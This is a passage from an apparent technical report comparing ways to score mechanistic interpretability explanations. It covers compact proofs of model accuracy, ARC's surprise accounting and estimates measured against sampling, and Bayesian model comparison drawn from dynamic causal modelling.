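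Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that a reader with unlimited computing power is a poor model of a human one. They point to epiplexity, a measure that Finzi and colleagues proposed in 2026 for observers with limited computing power, as one that better captures the structure a reader can extract. The definition of usable information limits the reader for a similar reason.

A limit on computing time would rule out the training script, but the limit is another choice that can change the ranking. It would also only partly replace a limit on human effort. A computer can run the 50-neuron network in a fraction of a second, so a time limit would still allow its raw weights as a description, even though a person would learn much more from the sets of neurons and the three numbers.

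## Scoring an explanation by the proof it makes possible

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposed a score that counts computation instead of bits. The method turns an explanation into a program that proves the network answers at least a certain share of inputs correctly. An explanation scores well if its program runs quickly and the guaranteed share is close to the network's true accuracy.

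The program, C, takes the network's weights and returns a number. The researchers first prove by hand that this number is never too high, whatever the weights:

C(M) ≤ accuracy(M) for every network M of the given design

Running the program on a particular network then completes the proof for that network. The record of this run makes up almost all of the proof, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the run. Because the inequality has to hold for every network, a false explanation can lower the guarantee but cannot raise it above the true value.

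Two proofs need no explanation of the network. The trivial proof states that accuracy is at least 0%, which takes no computation. The brute-force proof runs the network on every possible input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes the most computation. Someone who has only the raw weights has to use brute force, so a perfect fit is no longer enough to make the weights a good explanation. An explanation is useful by this standard if it allows a proof that takes much less computation than brute force and still guarantees accuracy far above 0%.

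### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. A transformer is the type of network behind most language models. It uses attention, which takes a weighted average of information from different positions in the input. The networks averaged 99.92% accuracy on the 64⁴, or 16.8 million, possible inputs.

The explanation is that the networks give larger numbers more weight and copy the number with the most weight. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4. The order of the numbers hardly matters. When the researchers removed the part of attention that depends on position, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%.

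They wrote 102 proof strategies that use this explanation to different degrees. The table shows averages over the 151 networks for some of these strategies and for the trivial proof.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | almost none | 0% |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging step | 2²¹ (2.1 million) | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ (2.1 million) | 70.2% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
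| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ (141 trillion) | 99.9% |

The cubic proof uses the fact that attention is a weighted average. It checks only sequences made up of the largest number, the last number and at most one other. For the input 9, 23, 50, 17, these are the sequences containing only 50, 17 and 9, and those containing only 50, 17 and 23. Gross and colleagues prove that if the network is right on all of these, it is also right on the original input, because mixing the 9 and the 23 cannot distort the output more than the worse of the two would alone. The number of combinations then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of the fourth power, and the program can reuse many intermediate results. This proof needs about four million times less computation than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is only 4.6 percentage points lower.

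The sub-cubic proof uses more of the explanation. Since a number's weight depends mainly on its size, the program can group all small enough numbers together and assume that the input contains the most harmful of them. This proof takes a sixteenth as much computation as the cubic proof, but the guarantee falls to 70.2%.

Part of this loss comes from taking the worst case of each part separately. Suppose the right answer's lead over the others is the sum of two quantities, which are 10 and 0 on some inputs and 0 and 10 on the rest. The lead is always 10, but a program that finds the minimum of each quantity separately can guarantee only 0. Gross and colleagues reduced such losses with an averaging step, which moves the predictable part of one quantity into the other before taking the worst cases. Without this step, the guarantee was half as high for about the same amount of computation. Both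 proofs start from the same explanation of the network, so the score depends partly on how skilfully someone wrote the proof.

### Why a faithful explanation gives a better guarantee

An explanation describes an idealized network, and the real network always differs from it somewhat. Circuit tests replace the unexplained parts with zeros, means or resampled values, while a proof in effect uses the worst-case values.

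Suppose the right answer leads by 5 logits in the idealized network. If the program can prove that the real network's deviations reduce this lead by at most 3, the real network must be right on that input. If it can prove only a bound of 6, the input doesn't count towards the guarantee, even if the true reduction is 1. A more faithful explanation leaves smaller deviations, so more inputs count towards the guarantee with the same amount of computation.

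Gross and colleagues found some evidence of this among their 151 networks. Several of their proofs assume that attention depends on a single direction, which represents the size of the number. For proofs of the same length, the guarantee was higher for networks that fitted this assumption better. In the clearest case, the fit accounted for 41% of the variation in the guarantee. These comparisons apply one explanation to many networks. Testing whether the score can rank rival explanations requires applying several explanations to the same networks, as Wu and colleagues did for group multiplication.

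### The dispute over group multiplication

Chughtai et al. and Stander et al. both studied networks with one hidden layer that take two reorderings of five objects and output the result of applying one after the other. There are 120 reorderings, so there are 14,400 possible inputs.

According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network stores a matrix for each reordering, chosen so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined reordering. Such a set of matrices is called a representation. The hidden neurons multiply the two input matrices, and the output layer compares the product with the matrix of each candidate answer. The comparison uses the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, which is largest for the right answer. In the network they examined most closely, the traces from two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Replacing the logits with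 this approximation reduced the network's loss by 70%.

According to Stander and colleagues, each neuron tests whether the answer belongs to a certain coset, such as the set of reorderings that move object 1 to place 5. The first reordering determines where object 1 is halfway through, and the second determines which halfway place leads to place 5. The network encodes these halfway places as numbers from −4 to 4, with opposite signs for the two inputs, so the numbers cancel exactly when the places match. If their sum is positive, the neuron fires, which rules out every answer that moves object 1 to place 5, and other neurons cover the negative sums. With five objects and five places, 25 such tests identify the answer.

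Both algorithms solve the task, but the first requires the neurons to compute a matrix product, while the second requires the same neurons to test coset membership. Stander and colleagues looked for the stored matrices and found them only for the simplest representation, which records whether a reordering takes an odd or even number of swaps. They argued that the logits resemble traces because the network in effect counts the cosets that a candidate shares with the right answer, and they proved that this count correlates with the traces. When they removed every neuron whose values did not follow cosets, accuracy stayed the same in 126 of 128 networks.

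They then tested their account with interventions, but Wu and colleagues showed that these were weak evidence by repeating them on networks trained to add numbers modulo 53. Under addition, these numbers form a group whose only smaller subgroup is the trivial one, so a coset algorithm is impossible. The interventions still had the same kinds of effect. For example, swapping the two inputs' stored values cut average accuracy to 1% in the original networks and 4% in the new ones.

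Another intervention replaced the neurons' activation function, which sets negative values to zero, with the absolute value. Stander and colleagues had argued that the matrix account did not predict the resulting fall in loss, but the loss also fell in the networks that could not be using cosets.

### A third explanation and its proofs

Wu and colleagues found a more specific structure in the weights, a small set of vectors they call a ρ-set (ρ is the usual symbol for a representation). Multiplying these vectors by any matrix of the representation only rearranges them. The main representation in these networks uses 4 × 4 matrices, and its ρ-set has five evenly spaced vectors. Each matrix rearranges the five vectors in the same way that the corresponding reordering rearranges the five objects. The network has at least one neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs of vectors, and all these neurons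 project the vectors onto one shared direction.

When the neurons' contributions are added up, a candidate's logit depends only on how the candidate differs from the right answer, not on which inputs led to that answer. This symmetry makes a short proof possible. The program builds an idealized network with this structure and runs it once, which gives the right answer's lead on all 14,400 inputs. It then calculates a limit on how far the real network can deviate from the idealized one, and counts the inputs on which the lead is larger than this limit.

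For the coset account, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that averages each neuron's weights within cosets. Where the account leaves something open, such as the exact values a neuron takes on different cosets, the program has to use the worst case. They did not write a separate program for the matrix account, which does not explain how the neurons multiply the matrices.

Wu and colleagues ran the programs on 100 networks. Brute force took 2.20 seconds on average and confirmed an accuracy of 100%. The ρ-set program took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed an accuracy of 50.4% on average. The coset program guaranteed 0% for every network. They give no running time for the coset program, but the number of operations it needs grows with the square of the group's size, as it does for the ρ-set program. For brute force, the number grows with the cube.

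The ρ-set average combines guarantees near 100% for about half the networks with guarantees of 0% for the rest. Wu and colleagues inspected the weights and found that 45 of the 100 networks did not fit the explanation. In some, the neurons did not share one direction, and others lacked some of the 25 pairs. The average guarantee for the remaining 55 networks was 91.7%.

### What the proofs settled and what the weights settled

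The proofs showed that the ρ-set explanation accounts for almost all of the accuracy of about half the networks. Wu and colleagues used the failed proofs to identify the networks it does not cover. The result did not hold equally well for other groups, and 78% of the networks trained on the even reorderings of five objects did not fit the explanation.

The proofs did not refute the coset account. A guarantee of 0% can mean that an explanation is false, that it is incomplete, or that the program relies on needlessly pessimistic assumptions. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their program may rely on such assumptions, and they say the coset account contains real observations that its score does not reflect. A high guarantee is therefore strong evidence for an explanation, but a low one is only weak evidence against it.

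Wu and colleagues needed the weights and some algebra to work out how the earlier accounts are related. In all the networks they examined, each neuron drew on a single representation and was roughly constant within cosets, the two properties reported before. They proved that a neuron has both properties exactly when its values come from a ρ-set. Each earlier team had described individual neurons correctly, but neither had fully explained how the neurons work together.

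The new explanation also accounts for a puzzling result from Chughtai and colleagues. Two representations of this group have 4 × 4 matrices, but networks learn one far more often than the other. The smallest ρ-set has five vectors for the common representation and ten for the rare one, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons for the common one and 100 for the rare one. This prediction did not depend on the proofs, but it is good evidence for the explanation because Wu and colleagues did not design it to make that prediction.

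### Cost and tightness have no common unit

The method clearly ranks two explanations only when one is at least as good as the other on both the number of operations its proof needs and the guarantee it gives. If one explanation allowed a proof with the cubic proof's figures and a second allowed a proof with the sub-cubic proof's figures, the first would guarantee 25 percentage points more, but the second would need one-sixteenth as many operations. Researchers can limit the number of operations and compare the guarantees, but the choice of limit can decide the winner. The second explanation would win at 10 million operations and the first at 40 million. Description length avoids this problem because it measures both complexity and errors in bits.

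The measured computation also leaves out the search for the explanation. Wu and colleagues ran their automated search several times on each network and kept the version with the highest guarantee. Choosing the best run cannot invalidate the guarantee, but a rival explanation may look worse than it is if it gets less searching. The ranking also depends on which quantity the proof bounds. When Wu and colleagues tried to bound the networks' loss instead of their accuracy, they got no meaningful guarantees even for the ρ-set explanation.

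### Whether proofs can scale

Worst-case errors can grow much faster than actual errors. In the transformers that Gross and colleagues studied, the attention pattern comes from multiplying four matrices. Approximating the product by a single direction leaves a small error. To save computation, they also tried approximating each matrix before multiplying. The worst-case error was then orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the guarantee became trivial.

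Depth makes this worse. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives a rule for carrying an error bound from one layer to the next:

εₗ ≤ Kₗ εₗ₋₁ + δₗ

Here εₗ is the largest possible error after layer l, Kₗ is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference, and δₗ is the new error the explanation adds at that layer. If each layer can double a difference, an error of 0.01 could grow to 10.24 after ten layers. Real errors may largely cancel out, but a proof can rely on this only if someone can show why they must cancel.

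The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work by Gross and colleagues, concluded that provable guarantees are unworkable for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that a proof must account for every way parts of a network could interact, including ways that have nothing to do with the behaviour. Ruling out an interaction means proving that structure is absent, which is often very hard. For instance, nobody has proved that the digits of π are equally common in the long run, although there is no known reason why they should not be. ARC therefore turned to heuristic explanations, which assume no further structure until someone points it out.

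Gross and colleagues partly agree. They suspect there is often no short, understandable reason why errors don't build up across layers, and suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with typical-case ones. In 2026, Barez and colleagues likewise reported a clear gap between mechanistic explanations and safety guarantees. Ayonrinde and Jaburi judged several methods against a list of explanatory virtues and favour compact proofs, but they consider scaling these proofs to much larger models an open problem.

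Researchers who still use the method defend it mainly as a measure of explanations. In the AXRP podcast interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025), Gross described proofs as a way to measure how much an explanation compresses a model. *Compact Proofs* (Topos Institute, 2024), a presentation by Gross's team, adds that researchers can optimize whatever they can measure, and that a trustworthy measure could help automate the search for explanations.

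*Interactions between crosscoder features*, for which Gross is a contact author, applies this approach to crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders that reconstruct the activations of several layers from one shared set of features. The paper gives a general procedure for turning a crosscoder into a proof, so that researchers would not have to write a new proof by hand for each network and task. For simplicity, the proof treats each neuron as if only its strongest feature mattered and counts the influence of all other features as error.

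The researchers used this error as a penalty when training crosscoders on a language model with 33 million parameters. The strongest feature's average share of the input to a neuron rose from 30% to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction quality. In one layer, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 63% of a penalized crosscoder's performance, compared with 10% for an ordinary one.

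These results support the claim that the error term is useful, but they do not answer ARC's objection. The paper reports that its guarantees are still vacuous for the full model, although not within a single layer of neurons. If the guarantees for two explanations of the full model are both vacuous, we cannot use the proofs to rank them. For now, the method can compare explanations of small networks, and perhaps of single layers in larger ones.

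## Surprise accounting

A heuristic explanation, ARC's alternative to a proof, assumes no structure beyond what someone has pointed out. For example, the default estimate is that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros. A later discovery could overturn this estimate, but not a proof. ARC hopes to make such estimates reliable by searching thoroughly for structure.

In ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Mike Winer shows how heuristic estimation differs from sampling by estimating what share of the numbers up to 2³⁰ have an even number of prime factors. The default estimate is one half. If someone checks 1,000 numbers and finds that 600 have an even number of prime factors, sampling would give an estimate of 60%. A heuristic estimate uses the known results for those 1,000 numbers and one half for all the others, so it rises by less than one ten-millionth. It would change more only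 if someone gave a reason why the unchecked numbers should resemble the checked ones.

Interpretability researchers already reason this way. If one neuron that detects curves feeds another, they assume no third neuron cancels the signal unless someone finds one. ARC also wrote a heuristic explanation of the transformers that output the largest of four numbers. The explanation roughly follows the cubic proof but estimates errors instead of bounding them, and its estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' guarantees were.

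### Two kinds of surprise

Jacob Hilton of ARC introduced surprise accounting in June 2024 as a way to score these explanations. The score is

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation

The first term counts the coincidences the explanation relies on, meaning facts about the network that could easily have been otherwise. The second is the code length of the behaviour under the probabilities the explanation supports. A lower total is better. The two terms correspond to proof length and tightness in compact proofs, but both are in bits, so researchers can add them. ARC compares the total to the Bayesian information criterion.

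### A circuit that always outputs TRUE

ARC's worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. The inputs feed two trees of seven AND or OR gates each, and a final gate combines the two results. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 input combinations.

| Structure pointed out so far | Bits for the explanation | Bits for the outputs | Total |
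|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The pattern of NOT gates as well | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The pattern of AND and OR gates as well | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, TRUE and FALSE are equally likely on every input, so each of the 256 outputs takes one bit.

The final gate could have been AND or OR, so it takes one bit to specify OR. An OR gate outputs FALSE only when both its inputs are FALSE, so on random inputs it outputs TRUE with probability 0.75. Each output now takes log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 0.415 bits.

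The next pattern is in the wires, which may or may not have NOT gates. Each of the 14 wires in the top half pairs with its counterpart in the bottom half, and the two wires into the final gate form a fifteenth pair. In each of the eight pairs nearest the inputs, exactly one wire has a NOT gate. In each of the other seven, either both wires have one or neither does. Each of these 15 facts had a 50% chance of being true, so together they contribute 15 bits of surprise.

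Because of this pattern, the two halves tend to produce opposite values. The paired wires nearest the inputs always carry opposite values, a correlation of −1. If they lead into an AND gate in one half and an OR gate in the other, the gates' outputs are opposite too. If they lead into two gates of the same kind, the correlation disappears on average. So far nobody has pointed out any pattern in the gates, so both cases are equally likely and the correlation halves at each layer, reaching −0.125 at the final OR gate. This negative correlation makes it less likely that both of that gate's inputs are FALSE, so the probability of TRUE rises to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125, or 0.78125.

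The last pattern is that wherever one half has an AND gate, the other has an OR gate. There are seven such pairs, so this takes seven bits. By De Morgan's laws, negating an AND gives the OR of the negated inputs, and negating an OR gives the AND of the negated inputs. The bottom half is therefore the negation of the top half, so one of the two must be TRUE and the outputs are no longer surprising at all.

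### Facts that help only in combination

The NOT pattern takes 15 bits and saves 15.08, so it is almost worthless on its own. The pattern of AND and OR gates would be worse on its own, adding seven bits and saving none, because the estimate stays at 75% without the NOT pattern. Together the two patterns save 84 bits.

A search that accepts only improvements can therefore miss the best explanation. If it adds one fact at a time, it stops at 107.25 bits, because any further fact about a single gate, wire or pair adds one bit to the total without changing the 75% estimate.

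A search that can add two facts at once does better. Suppose it finds that the two halves end in different kinds of gate, and that the wires into the final gate match (both have a NOT gate or neither does). On random inputs, the half that ends in AND outputs TRUE a quarter of the time, and the half that ends in OR three quarters of the time. The final gate then outputs TRUE with probability 13/16, and the total falls to 3 + 76.7 = 79.7 bits. This is a much better intermediate step than the complete NOT pattern, although it uses only two of the 22 remaining facts.

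ARC proposed searching by gradient descent, adjusting an explanation's free parameters while the network trains. Adjusting many parameters together might keep the search from getting stuck, but gradient descent also proceeds by small improvements, so it may not find the explanation with the lowest total surprise even if the scoring method is good.

### When to stop looking

ARC's stopping rule compares the total surprise with the amount of optimization that produced the behaviour. Picking one candidate out of 2ᵏ takes k bits of optimization. Hilton built the circuit by choosing the top half at random, copying and negating it, and joining the halves with an OR gate. About one random circuit in 2²³ (8.4 million) would have the same patterns, so this construction took 23 bits of optimization. The explanation also totals 23 bits, so there is no reason to expect a better one unless the random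 choices happened to create another pattern.

The rule can also show that an explanation is missing. The circuit has 15 AND or OR gates and 30 wires that may carry a NOT gate, so 45 bits specify it completely, and nobody could have used more than that to select it. The totals of 107 and 79.7 bits are both well above this limit, so a researcher could tell that there was more structure to find without knowing what it was.

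Some behaviour has no short explanation. If a circuit computed a cryptographic hash function, ARC would not expect to do better than treating its output as random. Memorized facts are similar. Suppose a network has learned the answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions. A lookup table explains them with 1,000 bits. If a 50-bit rule predicts the answers with 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time, 469 bits of surprise remain, for a total of 519 bits, and the rule is the better explanation. If no rule does better than the table, ARC accepts the table as good enough.

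Researchers can't test a large network on every input, so they would have to score explanations on a sample. For the circuit, the full 23-bit explanation beats the 3-bit one only if the sample contains at least 67 inputs. With a sample that large, the winning explanation can reveal that the circuit outputs TRUE on every input, which the sample alone could not establish.

### Why MDL would choose a different circuit

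When a reader asked how surprise accounting differs from the minimum description length (MDL) principle, Hilton replied that they apply the same basic idea to different problems. MDL selects a model for a dataset. If the data are the 256 inputs and their outputs, MDL would select a circuit that ignores its input and returns TRUE. If MDL had to use the same kinds of gate, it could select "x₁ OR NOT x₁". Either circuit describes the outputs perfectly, but neither explains why the original circuit, with its 15 AND and OR gates, never outputs FALSE. A heuristic explanation of that behavior has to start from the original circuit.

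MDL could take the circuit's arrangement of gates as the data instead. The two patterns and the final OR gate would then save 23 bits by shortening its description from 45 bits to 22. Surprise accounting adds these same 23 bits to the score. MDL would reward any pattern that shortened the description of the gates, even one that had nothing to do with the behaviour, while surprise accounting rewards a pattern only if it makes the outputs less surprising by more bits than it takes to point the pattern out.

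An implementation can easily lose this connection to the mechanism. *candle-mi 0.1.8*, an interpretability software package, has a function named after surprise accounting that reports how often a network and an estimator give the same answer, without counting bits. The supplied estimator is the correct solution to the task, so high agreement shows that the network performs the task well. Two networks with entirely different mechanisms could get the same score.

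### The choice of reference class

The bit counts for the circuit depend on the choice of reference class. Hilton's class contains circuits in which every two-input gate is AND or OR with equal probability, and every wire has an even chance of a NOT gate. Other classes give different scores for the same circuit:

- If there were four equally likely kinds of gate, the final OR gate would take 2 bits and the seven pairs of gates 14. The full explanation would total 31 bits.
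- If only 30% of wires carried NOT gates, the NOT pattern would take 15.5 bits instead of 15. Adding it to the final OR gate would then make the total worse, reversing the second and third rows of the table.
- If the class contained only circuits made by copying and negating one half, the patterns would not be surprising. The full explanation would total 1 bit, for the final OR gate.

The full explanation is so far ahead that it stays first under many such changes, but a lead of a few bits may not survive them. Hilton called the choice of class somewhat arbitrary and an obstacle to formalizing the method. Hilton also wanted to allow explanations that combine several classes or use subjective classes that match no precise prior, and acknowledged that the core issue was unresolved. In October 2024, *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* still described surprise accounting as an informal framework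 with many details missing.

This is the same difficulty as choosing a description language in MDL. It is harder to resolve for a trained network than for a circuit, because a circuit has a short list of possible parts.

### Counts for trained networks

ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) presents a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters and gives a surprise count for one of the smallest, which has ten. This network takes two numbers, x₀ and then x₁, and has to output the position of the second largest, which with two inputs is the smaller one. It is wrong on about one in 13,000 random inputs.

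The network's answer depends on the sign of the difference between its two output scores:

Δ = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

Both coefficients are positive, and their values depend on which of six regions contains the point (x₀, x₁). If the coefficients were equal, the sign of Δ would always show which number was larger. In two regions they are equal to within about one part in 2,048, so the network errs only when the two numbers are nearly equal. In the other four regions they differ, but in a direction that keeps the answer right.

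ARC counted the facts that this explanation relies on:

| Fact checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of all ten parameters, and whether each of four is above or below 1 in size | 14 |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of four regions | 4 |
| The near-equality of the coefficients in two regions, at 11 bits each | about 22 |
| Total | about 40 |

The explanation predicts the error rate almost exactly, so the second term of the score is close to zero. Some steps add no bits because they don't depend on the parameters. For example, ARC rescaled the neurons to get an equivalent network that is easier to read, which is possible for any network of this design.

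ARC considers this network fully understood because 40 bits plausibly matches the optimization that training applied. That is a judgement, since nobody measured the optimization. The weights give only an upper limit, which would be 160 bits at 16 bits per parameter. The count also depends on a reference class, which treats every sign as a coin toss. Even then, one could argue for 39 bits, because swapping the two neurons gives an equivalent network, so two arrangements of signs would have worked equally well.

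Checking regions one by one would not work for deeper networks because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so the surprise would soon exceed the number of bits in the weights. For a 32-parameter network that handles three numbers with 98.5% accuracy, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. ARC believes it more or less fully understands this network, but it is less sure of this than it is for the smaller one.

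The next network that ARC studied closely has 432 parameters and handles ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. The researchers worked out what five of its 16 neurons do. Several of them track the largest number seen so far with one position left out. The researchers used this idea to build a larger network by hand, which reached 99%. But they could not match most of the trained network's neurons to the hand-built one's, and their approximations had larger errors for more complicated neurons. They call their explanation incomplete because they could not turn it into an adequate estimate of the network's accuracy, which this standard requires before an explanation can be scored.

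### Accuracy for a given amount of computation

ARC still defines full understanding by surprise accounting, but *AlgZoo* states that for practical purposes ARC now prioritizes an estimate's mean squared error for a given amount of computation. This measure is easier to work with and more relevant to ARC's main application, estimating the probability of failures too rare to appear in tests. ARC also considers it an easier goal than full understanding.

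The benchmark is random sampling. Running a network on N random inputs and averaging the results gives an expected squared error of

variance of the output / N

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets out the matching sampling principle, a conjecture that an estimate based on a network's structure can always do at least as well as sampling in about the same time. Every network should have an explanation, roughly as long as the network or shorter, that makes this possible. The estimate must be mechanistic, a term ARC has not formally defined. Loosely, it means that the estimate follows from the network's structure and does not assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones.

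Surprise accounting prevents an explanation from scoring well just by containing the answer, because asserting that the circuit always outputs TRUE is itself a 256-bit surprise under the default assumptions. The matching sampling principle needs a separate safeguard, so ARC requires one explanation to give good estimates, on average, for randomly chosen questions about the network. Because a single estimate could also be close by luck, ARC suggests testing a method on the 432-parameter network by adding noise to the weights many times and averaging the squared error.

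Compact proofs are scored in two separate units, a problem that comparing estimates with sampling partly solves. If an estimate takes as much computation as 100 runs of the network and is as accurate as 10,000 samples, it is a hundred times more efficient than sampling. The ranking of two explanations can still change with the budget. The measure also ignores length below the limit, and ARC accepts that an explanation may be as incomprehensible to people as the network. The measure can therefore rank explanations by how much they help an algorithm, but a person may learn nothing from a highly ranked one.

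The best results so far are for networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) starts from statistics of the inputs, such as means and variances, and approximates how each layer changes them. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, its estimates beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. But random weights contain no learned structure, so these experiments test the estimator without an explanation.

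Trained networks are much harder. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to match sampling on most of the larger networks in *AlgZoo*, including the one with 432 parameters. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* offers at least $100,000 in prizes for better estimates, but only for random networks. AIcrowd, which runs the contest with ARC, notes that current methods break down as networks get deeper.

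For trained networks, researchers would have to supply the learned structure as part of the explanation, and ARC does not yet know what form it should take. Winer suggests certain kinds of compression, including one based on sophistication. An object's sophistication is, roughly, the length of the shortest program that specifies a set in which the object looks like a random member. For a network, this would mean finding a distribution from which its unusual weights could be a typical draw. This is close to finding the right reference class, so the problem Hilton left open remains part of the new programme. Winer admits that ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial example.

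Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, describes two bets in *Returning to ARC*. The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour in the first place, which he thinks is less than 50% likely.

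## Bayesian odds between competing explanations

Neuroscientists have used Bayesian odds for about two decades to choose between explanations of how brain regions influence one another. In dynamic causal modelling, they compare several possible wiring diagrams of the same regions to find which one best accounts for a brain scan or an electrical recording. Interpretability researchers face a similar choice between circuits, although they can read a network's connections directly.

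*Structure Learning in Coupled Dynamical Systems and Dynamic Causal Modelling* (Jafarian, Zeidman and colleagues, 2019) describes the procedure, in which researchers write each hypothesis as a set of equations. Some equations give each brain region's activity over time, as a function of the experiment and the other regions' activity. The rest give the signal that this activity would produce in the scanner, plus random noise. Because of the noise, the equations give every possible recording a probability for any particular connection strengths. Averaging the actual recording's probability over a prior on those strengths gives the hypothesis's marginal likelihood.

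Researchers approximate the natural logarithm of this marginal likelihood by a quantity called the free energy:

F = average log-likelihood under q − KL(q‖prior)

Here q is an estimate of how probable each set of connection strengths is, given the recording. The first term measures fit. The second measures complexity, which is how far the recording has moved the estimate from the prior, so a connection whose estimate stays at its prior adds none. The difference in F between two hypotheses approximates the logarithm of their Bayes factor. By convention, a difference above 3 counts as strong evidence. A difference of 3 corresponds to odds of about 20 to 1, or a probability of about 95% for the favored hypothesis if the two were equally probable beforehand.

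The approximation can get the size of a lead badly wrong. In *An introduction to thermodynamic integration and application to dynamic causal models*, Aponte, Yao and colleagues (2021) compared the approximation with a slower method that samples many parameter settings. They tested both on scans from an experiment on attention to moving dots, using four models of the brain areas involved. The table gives each model's lead over model 1 in nats. The first row comes from an earlier analysis that used a different prior and a different way of solving the equations.

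| Method | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free energy, earlier analysis | 3.1 | 5.6 | 13.6 |
| Free energy | 11.4 | 13.4 | 15.2 |
| Sampling | 11.5 | 14.8 | 43.5 |

The ranking is the same in every row, but the odds favoring model 4 over model 3 are about 3,000 to 1 in the first row, 6 to 1 in the second and 3 trillion to 1 in the third. The approximation assumes that the probable parameter values form a bell curve, which suits nonlinear models poorly, and model 4 is the only nonlinear one. The search for the best fit can also stop at a local optimum. When Aponte and colleagues started it from ten different points, the estimates varied widely.

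The approximation did better on simulated data in the same paper, identifying the right model out of five in 199 of 200 datasets. *Limitations of Variational Laplace-Based Dynamic Causal Modelling for Multistable Cortical Circuits* (Asadpour, Azimi and Wong-Lin, 2026) tests harder cases, in which circuits can settle into more than one pattern of activity or behave chaotically. The standard method picked the right wiring out of three candidates every time, but it got the connection strengths wrong. When simulated with the estimated strengths, the chaotic circuit produced a regular oscillation. High odds for a wiring diagram are therefore weak evidence that its estimated connection strengths are right. A variant based on frequency spectra favoured the wrong wiring in both cases tested, although a different group-level analysis corrected one of them.

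The number of candidates is another difficulty. *Characterizing Network Search Algorithms Developed for Dynamic Causal Modeling* estimated ten sets of 65,536 models, one for each way to include or omit 16 connections. *Comparing Families of Dynamic Causal Models* (Penny, Stephan and colleagues, 2010) warns that picking the single best model becomes unreliable when there are many, and recommends comparing families instead, such as all the models with a certain connection and all the models without it. *Dynamic causal modelling revisited* adds that no model is the true one. The best model becomes more detailed as the data contain more information, so a comparison can show only that one model is better than another.

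### The likelihood split into virtues

People praise explanations for several qualities, such as fitting the facts, connecting them and being simple. In *From Probability to Consilience*, Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2020) argue that these qualities are parts of the calculation that gives each explanation a single probability under Bayes' rule. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopted Wojtowicz and DeDeo's definitions of these qualities as the Bayesian part of a framework for judging mechanistic explanations.

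The framework calls the likelihood P(x | E) the accuracy of explanation E on observations x. The prior is P(E | B), where B is the background theory. The logarithm of the accuracy splits into two terms:

log P(x | E) = Σ log P(xᵢ | E) + log [P(x | E) / Π P(xᵢ | E)]

The first term, descriptiveness, measures how well the explanation predicts each observation separately. The second, co-explanation, measures how much better the explanation predicts the observations together than separately.

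Three more virtues don't depend on the actual results. They are averages over the results that the explanation itself predicts:

- Precision = average of log P(x | E)
- Power = average of Σ log P(xᵢ | E)
- Unification = average of log [P(x | E) / Π P(xᵢ | E)]

Precision is the sum of power and unification, and it equals the negative entropy of the explanation's predictions. An explanation with high precision makes definite predictions, whether or not they come true.

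Rule A from the start of the report, which was right on 90 of 100 answers, illustrates these quantities. One version of the rule fixes its confidence at 90%, and the other puts a uniform prior on the confidence from 0 to 100%. The values are in bits.

| | Confidence fixed at 90% | Confidence left open |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptiveness | −46.9 | −100.0 |
| Co-explanation | 0 | 49.4 |
| Log of accuracy | −46.9 | −50.6 |
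| Power | −46.9 | −100.0 |
| Unification | 0 | 25.1 |
| Precision | −46.9 | −74.9 |

When the confidence isn't fixed, each answer on its own has a probability of one half, so descriptiveness is −100 bits. But each right answer makes high confidence more likely, and so makes the other right answers less surprising, which accounts for the 49.4 bits of co-explanation. The version with fixed confidence treats the answers as independent, so their joint probability is the product of their separate probabilities. The ratio in the formula is therefore 1, and its logarithm, the co-explanation, is zero whatever the results are. The fixed-confidence version still fits better overall.

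An explanation that specifies an exact algorithm also has zero co-explanation. It predicts every output with certainty, so no output can make another more predictable. Wojtowicz and DeDeo make the same point about data that cannot vary under an explanation. Co-explanation is therefore positive only when the explanation leaves open something that affects several observations.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi criticize circuit research for treating each task separately, and they recommend explanations whose parts recur across tasks. Their example is induction heads, attention components that continue repeated patterns in text and that models reuse for many purposes.

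Suppose an explanation gives even odds that a head serves two tasks or neither. Researchers remove the head, and both tasks fail. Under the explanation, each failure had a probability of one half, and so did both failures together, so descriptiveness is −2 bits and co-explanation is +1 bit. If the explanation had assigned probability 1 to the head serving both tasks, it would have predicted both failures with certainty, and co-explanation would be zero, even though the head is shared just as widely. Description length measures reuse better, because researchers have to describe a shared part only once.

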